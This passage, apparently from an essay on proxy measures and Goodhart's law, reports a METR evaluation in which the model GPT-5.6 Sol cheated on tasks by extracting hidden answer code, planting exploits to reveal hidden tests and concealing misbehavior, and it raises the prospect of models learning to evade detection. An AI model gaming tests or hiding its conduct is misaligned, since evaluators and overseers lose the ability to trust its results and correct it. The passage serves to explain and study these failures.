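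Current systems show why answers to questions are a poor measure. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, reported that it had detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with its standard setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task disallows. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it included exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests.

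METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. If METR counts the cheating attempts as failures, as it normally does, the estimate is 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40. If it discards them, the estimate is 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400. If it counts them as successes, the estimate exceeds 270 hours. In the terms used for proxies, counting cheating as success scores the model on V, passing the test, while counting it as failure comes closest to scoring it on U, doing the task as intended. METR considers none of the three estimates a robust measurement, and notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

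A model that has read as much text as GPT-5.6 Sol has almost certainly encountered Goodhart's law, and the task had ruled out some of the strategies METR counted. METR also observed that the model concealed misbehavior, which suggests some grasp of what people would object to. Still, METR is reassured by how open the misbehavior was, because this suggests that OpenAI's monitoring would catch worse tendencies too. If future models misbehaved much less, METR could become more concerned, because the models might have learned to evade detection. Ruling that out would take deep access to a developer's internal systems, which a traditional pre-release evaluation doesn't provide.
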